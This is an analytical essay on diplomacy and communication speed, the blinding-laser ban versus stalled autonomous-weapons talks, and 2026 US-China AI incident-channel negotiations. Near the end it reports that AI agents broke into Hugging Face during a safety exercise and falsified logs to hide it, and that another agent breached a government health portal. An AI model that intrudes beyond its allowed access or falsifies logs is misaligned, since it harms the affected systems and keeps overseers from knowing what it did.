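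The American cuts of 2025 offer a rougher test, because they affected offices that worked on many subjects. Researchers could compare negotiations that lost their expert office with those that kept it. That comparison could be biased, though, because Rubio may have closed the offices whose work he valued least.

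## Does faster communication make agreement more likely?

Even well-staffed negotiators lose time if a leader's message takes half a day to arrive or the next session is a year away. Three speeds matter: how fast leaders can exchange messages, how fast a capital can instruct its negotiators, and how soon bargaining sessions follow one another. But more speed does not always help, and in some crises delay has made it easier to back down.

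### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the 26th Khrushchev offered Kennedy a way out, writing that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there.

A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. Embassy staff had to translate, encode and cable it. The cable, published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), reached the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the embassy received the letter. Before Kennedy could answer, Khrushchev had sent a tougher letter demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey.

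Kennedy sent his reply at 8:05 p.m. on the 27th, nearly 23 hours after the first letter reached the White House. Washington therefore spent about twice as long deciding on a reply as it had waiting for the letter, though the second letter had complicated the decision.

Both sides found faster ways to communicate. Kennedy also gave his reply to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, 1962). The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, reported that the president's brother Robert had given him the number of a direct telephone line to the White House (*Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*). Khrushchev agreed in a broadcast on October 28 to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy replied before the official text had arrived.

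Slow communication did not cause the Cuban missile crisis, though faster messages would have reduced the risk of acting on an outdated letter. Mullins (2013), in *Embassy Moscow*, describes a meeting on 16 October at which Khrushchev assured the American ambassador in person that a port the Soviets were building in Cuba was only for fishing. Kennedy learned of the missiles that day and kept quiet about them until the 22nd. The diplomat Charles Bohlen wanted him to write to Khrushchev privately first, but Kennedy's advisers feared that Khrushchev would use the letter to outmanoeuvre them. Each leader could have told the other more and chose not to. The settlement also required Kennedy to concede something, which he did by secretly assuring Khrushchev that the missiles in Turkey would be removed.

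### The hotline

Both governments had proposed better communications earlier in 1962, but the Soviet Union would accept them only as part of a disarmament programme. In December, after the crisis, the United States suggested a direct link as a separate step. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June, about six months later.

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters and had no telephone. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. Written messages were less likely to be misunderstood than a conversation through interpreters.

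The White House (1963) said the hotline would reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation, and its best-known use fits that aim. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the area to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

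The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt unilaterally, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide. The hotline let the two governments explain themselves, but their disagreement went beyond the facts because each still wanted to limit the other's influence in the region.

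### Calls that China did not answer

A direct line also helps only if the other side is willing to answer. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, yet for hours American officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

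In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

China may have stayed silent for different reasons in 2001 and 2023. In 2001, its officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. If so, a faster line would not have helped, but authority to give a provisional answer might have. In 2023, the refusal was deliberate. Some analysts think Beijing distrusts crisis lines because they make American patrols near China safer and so encourage more of them. If these analysts are right, the two governments disagree about whether to lower the risk at all, which matters for the AI incident channel they announced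 in September 2026.

### The telegraph and the envoy's discretion

The historian David Nickles studied an earlier increase in the speed of communication, the telegraph, in *Under the Wire* (2003). Before the telegraph, an envoy across the Atlantic waited weeks for an answer from his capital, so he had to make many decisions himself. Cables let foreign ministries direct envoys day by day. Nickles argues that envoys lost much of their independence as a result, and that crises moved faster, leaving less time for leaders to think and for public anger to fade.

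When a government controls its envoy more tightly, the other side can be more confident that it will honour what he offers, but he is less able to explore ideas that his capital has not approved. According to one member of Gerard Smith's delegation, Washington refused when the delegation asked to change its MIRV proposal.

An envoy who ignores his instructions may get no closer to an agreement. In July 1982 Paul Nitze, the American negotiator on intermediate-range missiles, went for a walk in the woods near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. They worked out a compromise that neither government had authorised, and both governments rejected it. Acting without authorisation helped the two men agree on a text, but it could not make their governments willing to accept it.

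### The Trent affair

On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, US Navy captain Charles Wilkes stopped a British mail ship, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. The first transatlantic cable had failed in 1858 after a few weeks, so the news did not reach London until 27 November. The British government was furious and drafted a demand for the men's release and an apology. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, softened the draft by suggesting that Wilkes might have acted without orders.

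The demand left on 1 December and reached Washington on the 18th. The British minister there, Lord Lyons, had instructions to discuss it informally first and did not present it formally until the 23rd, which gave the Americans extra days before the seven-day deadline began. Many Americans had celebrated Wilkes as a hero in November, but by Christmas the excitement had faded and the danger of a second war was clearer. President Lincoln's cabinet agreed on the 26th to release the envoys.

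Nickles uses the affair to show how slow communication can help keep the peace. With a working cable, the British demand could have arrived while Americans were still celebrating, and Lyons would have had less freedom to delay it.

But slow communication also delayed reassuring news. On 30 November Secretary of State William Seward wrote to London that Wilkes had acted without orders, and the British foreign secretary did not hear this until 19 December. By cable, Seward's message could have arrived before the British demand sailed. Britain also used the weeks of waiting to send thousands of troops to Canada. Time probably helped because Lincoln had a strong reason to give way, since he could hardly risk fighting Britain and the Confederacy together. If he had wanted war, the same weeks would have helped both sides prepare for it.

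### How often negotiators meet

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models the gap between sessions. Several parties divide a gain. At the start of each session, every party announces the smallest share it will accept. Each commitment then holds with probability ρ. If a commitment fails, for example because new evidence gives a government an excuse to retreat, that party is free to take less. A randomly chosen party, whose own commitment lapses, then makes a proposal. The others vote, and if the proposal fails, all the parties try again at the next session, when the gain is worth a little less.

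Suppose three governments divide a gain of 100, commitments hold 40% of the time, and each session of delay reduces the gain's value by 10%. If all three must agree, each government demands about 41, although the three demands total more than 100. Waiting for the next session is worth about 29 to each.

| Commitments that hold among the two voters | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | The proposer keeps 41 and pays each of the others 29 |
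| One | 48% | The committed government gets 41 and the other two get 29 each |
| Both | 16% | No deal, because paying both would leave the proposer only 18 |

If all the governments asked for less, they could always agree at once. With demands of 35, the proposer could give both of the others what they asked for and keep 30, the same as it would expect from waiting. But one government could raise its demand to 40. It would gain 5 if the other voter's commitment failed, because the proposer could then give that voter only 30. It would lose 5 if the other's commitment held, because the deal would slip to the next session. When commitments have a 40% chance of holding, failure is more likely, so a government gains on average by raising its demand, and the lower demands don't last.

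Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so it makes a deal with whichever government asks for less. If one government demands 41 and its rival asks for 40, the first gets nothing. The two therefore undercut each other until neither asks for more than waiting is worth. The proposer gives one partner 30, keeps 70 and settles in the first session. Miettinen and Vanberg find that any rule short of unanimity has this effect, even one that allows only a single party to be outvoted.

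More parties make unanimity much slower, because nearly all the commitments have to fail in the same session. Their formulas give these results if commitments still hold 40% of the time:

| Parties | Chance of agreement in each session | Average number of sessions | How often commitments must hold for prompt agreement to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 1.2 | 50% |
| 5 | 48% | 2.1 | 79% |
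| 10 | 7% | 14 | 92% |

In the last column, firmer commitments make agreement more likely because a government gains from an excessive demand only when others back down. If they rarely do, it has less reason to gamble on one.

This is also why the gap between sessions matters. The longer the gap, the more time there is for something to undermine a commitment. If commitments fail at an average rate of λ a year, prompt agreement among n parties is possible only if the gap in years is no longer than

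ln 2 / (λ(n − 2))

With one failure a year on average, three parties could meet every eight months, but ten would have to meet about once a month. Many international bodies meet far less often. The main UN climate conference, for example, takes place once a year.

In the model, frequent sessions make prompt agreement possible but not certain, because the parties can still get stuck making excessive demands. The result also assumes that governments can renew their commitments at every session, however soon it comes. But a minister who has made a public promise may remain bound by it for years, even if the parties meet monthly.

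Meeting more often barely changes the average delay in the two-party game that illustrated Fearon's argument, because each side is still holding out for the same better share. The delay is 4.8 years with yearly sessions and 4.9 years with monthly ones.

The case for majority rule is weaker for treaties than for the European Union laws that partly inspired the model. An outvoted EU member must obey the law, but a state that dislikes a treaty can stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with the landmine ban. The model also assumes that every agreement is worth making, so it leaves out the harm a majority could do to those it outvotes.

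### AI tools in negotiation

AI systems can translate a letter in seconds, compare drafts and search old negotiating records. They could have removed some of the delay in 1962, though not the 23 hours before Kennedy replied. Small delegations might gain most, because a tool that summarises discussions in several drafting groups at once would partly make up for having too few staff.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI communication tools help governments reach an agreement sooner. The closest evidence comes from other settings. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a language model write group statements on divisive British political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. However, they were members of the public who didn't answer to a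 government and had nothing to lose by agreeing.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with each other. Agents with a warmer manner did better on all the main measures. The agents had full authority to accept a deal, whereas a diplomat must usually persuade several ministries first.

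Faster analysis could also make a crisis worse. If both governments use AI to assess an incident within minutes, each may feel pressure to act before officials have checked the facts. Leaders could avoid some of this pressure by using the time saved on translation to think longer, but that is harder when a rival replies immediately.

### Misunderstanding and conflicts of interest

In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend its restrictions on American trade, which were one of the main American grievances. The United States declared war two days later, before the news could cross the Atlantic. A telegraph might have prevented the War of 1812, but the fighting continued for more than two years after the news arrived, because the two countries also disagreed over the British navy's practice of forcing sailors from American ships into service.

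In late July 1914 the German emperor and the Russian tsar had the fast, direct contact that was missing in 1812. They exchanged telegrams in English for several days. A telegram from the emperor led the tsar to cancel a general mobilisation, but the tsar ordered it again the next day because his ministers and generals feared being unprepared if Germany attacked. Germany declared war on 1 August.

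Faster communication helps most when a government would act differently if it knew what the other side was doing or would accept. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* could prevent an escalation because the United States really was sending help to a damaged ship. Nixon wanted to keep MIRVs, so faster cables would only have delivered each side's refusal sooner.

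## Why were blinding lasers banned early while autonomous weapons are still under discussion?

In 1995 the United States and Russia both accepted a ban on lasers designed to blind people, but neither wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Better communication would do little for the current talks, because the two governments know each other's position and largely share it. The talks are held under the same treaty as the laser ban, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which governments add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The CCW also worked by consensus in 1995, so the rule that campaigners most often blame for the current deadlock was in force when governments agreed to the laser ban.

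### From the first proposal to the laser ban

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing lasers that blind soldiers. Most governments showed little interest. The laws of war already forbade weapons that cause needless suffering, but lawyers disagreed about whether this rule covered blinding. In 1988 a US Army legal review concluded that it did not.

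The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, held four meetings of military, medical and legal experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts established that a portable laser could burn the retina from far away and that doctors could not repair the damage.

By 1995 blinding lasers were close to production. A Chinese state company was advertising the ZM-87 at arms fairs, saying it could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser for use against enemy sights, which could also blind people.

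The United States resisted a ban until 1 September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and that it supported negotiations to prohibit them. Campaigners had pressed for this, and American officials had reason to fear that cheap blinding lasers would spread and be used against American pilots and soldiers. The first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Vienna on 25 September and adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October, six weeks after Perry's announcement. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that autumn.

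The ban on blinding lasers came early in the weapon's history, but it still took nine years from the first proposal. Most of that time was spent persuading governments that the problem was real. Once the main opponent changed its policy, the negotiators finished quickly because the experts preparing the conference had already worked on a text.

### What the protocol left out

The protocol forbids using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. The ban covers blinding people who are using the naked eye, ordinary glasses or contact lenses, but not people looking through binoculars or a gun sight.

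The ban let armies keep the lasers they relied on. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, damage enemy optical equipment and dazzle people temporarily. Accidentally blinding someone with one of these lasers does not break the ban, although the protocol requires armies to take feasible precautions against it. Some governments had wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever the device. The United States objected that soldiers using ordinary lasers might then be accused of war crimes, and the final text banned only laser weapons designed to blind.

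The protocol has no inspections and does not forbid states to develop or make the weapons. Those gaps would have been serious if armies had badly wanted blinding lasers, but the lasers offered them little. A laser needed a clear line of sight, the soldier firing it could not easily tell whether it had worked, and rifles and artillery could already put an enemy out of action. Even a country that led in the technology had more to fear from its spread than to gain from using it. Russia and China had both joined the protocol by the end of 1999, and the United States ratified it in 2009.

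### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a formal group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

Progress then slowed. After the December 2021 review conference, the ICRC (2021) called the decisions on autonomous weapons "missed opportunities", though it thought most states were ready to give up the most dangerous types. Governments that wanted a treaty started to organise elsewhere. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for urgent negotiations (ICRC, 2023). That October, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric,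 asked world leaders to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*).

In 2023 the CCW also gave its expert group a new mandate to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding what sort of instrument it would be. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, admitted in March 2026 that Guterres's deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

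The group had 30 hours of meeting time left when its last session began on 31 August. A South Korean campaigner who attended describes the arguments over wording in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. One was over whether a human had to choose "the specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets". Pakistan feared that the first version would exempt a machine told to attack anyone matching a profile, such as people in khaki carrying long objects, a description that could fit farmers with tools. The ICRC, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh also wanted the second version, but the first one stayed.

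Delegates also disagreed about whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Egypt argued that putting control first could let a state comply by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted judgment first, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea wanted control first and got it. After pressing for several days, Ireland and Norway secured a sentence saying that people must judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, however they exercise control.

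The experts adopted their report early on 5 September. Its agreed description of the weapons, as paraphrased in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), covers one or more weapons, working together, that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The report also includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had weakened or removed, including references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics and to whether a system is predictable. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

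By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, and 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 members. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The resolution called for "an instrument" but did not require it to be binding, so a government could vote for it and still prefer voluntary guidelines. Support for a treaty is therefore lower than the 163 votes suggest.

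### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had suggested taking two years. A majority backed a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week, but the text grew weaker as the conference went on:

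| Version | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate for 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
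| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The November rows come from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. By his account, the Russian delegation had already held up the agenda on Monday. Its head reportedly said later that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The majority kept offering weaker wording, and Russia rejected even the 2:00 version. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the Russian delegate was constrained by his instructions or using them as an excuse to refuse. Either way, he had little freedom to compromise.

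Under the final mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Some news reports described this as the start of formal negotiations, although Russia had kept the word "negotiations" out of the mandate.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", Anews reported. She regretted that procedural disputes had stopped governments from reviewing how they were carrying out the existing convention. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, saw the result as evidence that diplomacy could still work in a divided world, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, much as it had said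 in 2021. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Nakamitsu and the campaigners mostly agree on the facts, but they compare the result with different alternatives, one of which was no mandate at all. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But any member can still block the instrument in 2028, and then block its adoption as a protocol.

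### Why the opponents reject new law

The opponents' main argument is that the law already covers autonomous weapons. Under the laws of war, anyone who attacks, with any technology, must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. In an explainer published after the conference, Anews describes a split between governments that consider these rules adequate and governments that want specific ones.

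The United States has also argued for years that autonomy can save civilians, for example if a guided weapon recognises its target more reliably than a frightened soldier does. A treaty written now might ban a system that would have caused less harm than the weapon used in its place. A loosely worded ban might also cover existing defences on ships and bases that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The United States and Russia have therefore preferred voluntary guidelines, which governments can revise as the technology changes.

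The ICRC agrees that existing law restricts autonomous weapons, and it does not want to ban them all. But it thinks the law "does not provide all the answers". A commander must judge whether an attack is lawful, and it is unclear how to do so without knowing what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

The history of blinding lasers supports the ICRC here. The rule against needless suffering applied to lasers too, but government lawyers reached opposite conclusions about what it required. The protocol settled the question for that one type of weapon. The argument that autonomy may save lives is harder to answer because it depends on how well future systems perform. It is a much stronger objection to a broad ban than to a ban on weapons whose behavior nobody can predict.

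### Which explanation fits both cases?

Before the November conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Under majority voting, supporters of a protocol would probably have won. But the CCW banned blinding lasers under the same consensus rule. The 1995 Vienna conference that adopted that ban failed to agree on landmines, which armies were using in large numbers. The rule therefore explains how objectors can block a ban, but not why they object to some weapons and not others. The CCW also had only about 50 members in 1995, and the model of unanimous bargaining suggests that agreement should be harder among 128. The larger membership matters less than the model implies, because a few well-known opponents did most of the blocking in 2026.

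Blinding lasers were easier to define than autonomous weapons because a laser designed to blind is a recognisable object, while autonomy is a capability that many different weapons can have. This made the early talks on autonomous weapons confusing. It cannot fully explain the failure in November, because the experts had agreed on a description of the weapons ten weeks earlier. The 1995 definition was also neat partly because demand for blinding lasers was low, so negotiators could exempt every laser that armies wanted and still have something to ban.

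Autonomy is now valuable on the battlefield. Radio jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot, and many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Armies that depend on such software will be reluctant to give it up. But the talks on autonomous weapons were already deadlocked before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The ICRC had complained about missed opportunities two months earlier, in December 2021. The war probably made the deadlock harder to break.

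It is also unclear whether any army has used a fully autonomous weapon to target people directly, the use that concerns campaigners most. In August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed case, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Activists told reporters in November that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. These claims are hard to check because someone who sees an explosion can't tell whether a person approved the attack.

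The United States and Russia were on much better terms in 1995 than in 2026, when ThePrint described geopolitical tension as part of the difficult setting for the talks. But hostility did not stop the two countries from voting together in October and resisting the same wording in November. Hostility affects the talks more indirectly, because a government that expects to fight a capable enemy places a higher value on any weapon that might help.

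Military value is the explanation that fits the record best. It explains why the Vienna conference could ban lasers but not mines, why opposition to an autonomous weapons treaty came before the drone war in Ukraine, and why the United States gave up so little when it changed its mind in 1995. The evidence that lasers had low military value goes beyond the fact that states gave them up, which would make the argument circular if it were the only evidence. Armies had few lasers, had other ways to do the same job and had not built their plans around them. Still, the two weapons differ in many ways, so comparing them can make this explanation plausible but cannot prove it.

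The American reversal on blinding lasers in 1995 suggests one way the position on autonomous weapons could change. The United States gave up a weapon whose spread it had reason to fear. Autonomous weapons are spreading too, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, says that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build them. But while nobody needed blinding lasers to defend against blinding lasers, a government that fears cheap drones in the hands of others may conclude that it needs autonomous defences, including some that attack the people launching the drones.

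A narrow ban on autonomous weapons, modelled on the laser ban, would also be harder to write. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. This would still allow missile defences, but unlike the laser ban, it would affect weapons that armies want, such as drones for use against enemy soldiers.

### Should supporters leave the convention?

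Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties did after the CCW disappointed them. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had named the UN General Assembly as a place to start negotiations if consensus failed. A majority there could adopt a mandate that no single state could block. In November, nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), so a treaty would have signatories.

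The usual objection is that such a treaty would bind the countries that matter least. The United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the states most likely to make and use these weapons, would stay out. Their rivals might then hesitate to join, or might withdraw when they felt threatened, as some countries recently did from the landmine treaty. The laser protocol has weaker terms than the landmine treaty, but it binds the United States, Russia and China.

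Even without the military powers, a treaty could stop its members from buying or exporting autonomous weapons, settle their legal obligations, and make it more embarrassing for other countries to use the weapons. Britain and Japan sided with the United States on wording in September, but both joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties without it, so more countries could join than the current voting suggests. An export ban would work less well than it does for mines because software is easy to copy.

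The choice also depends on what the CCW is likely to produce by 2028. Suppose supporters value a coalition treaty at 3 if they start now, but at only 2 if they wait until 2028, because more armies will have adopted the weapons by then. Suppose also that they can't run both processes at once. If p is the chance that the CCW adopts a protocol worth V, waiting is better when

Vp + 2(1 − p) > 3, or p > 1 / (V − 2)

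A strong protocol that included the military powers might be worth 10, and a 13% chance of getting it would justify the wait. If reaching consensus means weakening the protocol until it is worth only 4, the chance must be above 50%. The lower value seems more likely, since on the night of 20 November the majority gave up most of what it wanted just to keep the talks going.

Supporters could draft a treaty in the General Assembly while the experts continue in Geneva, although small delegations would struggle to attend both sets of meetings, and opponents could use the new talks as an excuse to abandon the Geneva ones. Threatening to leave Geneva may not gain supporters much. The threat works on governments that would rather shape a treaty than be left outside it, and Russia showed no sign in November of being one of them. It might have more effect on countries such as Britain, Japan and South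 Korea, which would have to decide whether to follow Washington or help write the rules.

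## Do the United States and China have a window for agreement on AI?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, this agreement needed the consent of only two governments. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), but the governments have not agreed to limit the systems that either country may build.

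### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American delegates complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese delegates about American restrictions on technology, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November that year, nine weeks before Biden left office, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks had no second round, and in 2025 a trade war took up most of the two governments' attention.

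AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more practical framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure what the new channels would accomplish.

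US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the next official talks on AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. According to Wallstreetcn, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks. Unlike the Geneva delegates, both men have direct access to their presidents and meet often. But a dispute over tariffs or chips can now interrupt the AI talks too.

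Bessent said the next day that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). Trump and Xi confirmed the plan at a three-day summit in Washington later that week. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

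Each government published its own account, and the two match in substance. The White House said that Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | The same, in similar words |
| Dialogue (September) | The "China-US AI Dialogue", on risks and benefits | The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
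| Next exchange (September) | In November | By November |
| Human control (Shenzhen, November) | AI must always remain under human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

The September rows come from *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

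### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The two leaders also agreed to write an action plan for the wider relationship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the scope and operation of the incident channel were still unclear two months after the Washington summit.

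Bessent made the most specific claim about AI, telling the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This is much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing. No written statement from Shenzhen includes Bessent's version (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. When Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

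It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported beforehand that the two governments had scheduled it for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade talks. Those talks were active that week, since a new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on the 23rd and 24th. Either government could also count the presidents' conversation on the 19th as the promised exchange.

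### What the incident channel still needs

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

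AI was already on the two presidents' agenda before these incidents, so the incidents did not start the talks. But they showed that an AI system could attack computers in another country without orders from anyone, which gave the two governments an obvious subject to discuss through an incident channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

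A government must learn of an incident before it can warn the other country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even a company that wants to report may not know in time. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, an American warning would have arrived a week after the attack ended.

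The two governments must also agree on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would separate accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The warning convention that followed Chernobyl offers a model, because it covers radiation that may cross a border but exempts accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI would cover systems that reach computers in the other country but exempt military ones. The two governments could accept such a rule more easily, but it would exclude some of the most dangerous cases.

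Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would do this work or what would happen after an alert. The obvious American candidate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. Chinese officials might hesitate to report their failures to that department because it also writes the rules on chip exports to China.

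Triolo also says the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. This is hard because a warning without sensitive information may not be believable. Suppose Chinese investigators trace an intrusion to an American AI system and think there is a 20% chance that it was deliberate. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. Washington would send that message after every real accident, so its value as evidence depends on how often Washington would also send it after a deliberate attack.

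| How often a deliberate attacker would send the same message | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate, given the message |
|---|---|
| Always | 20% |
| Half the time | 11% |
| One time in ten | 2% |

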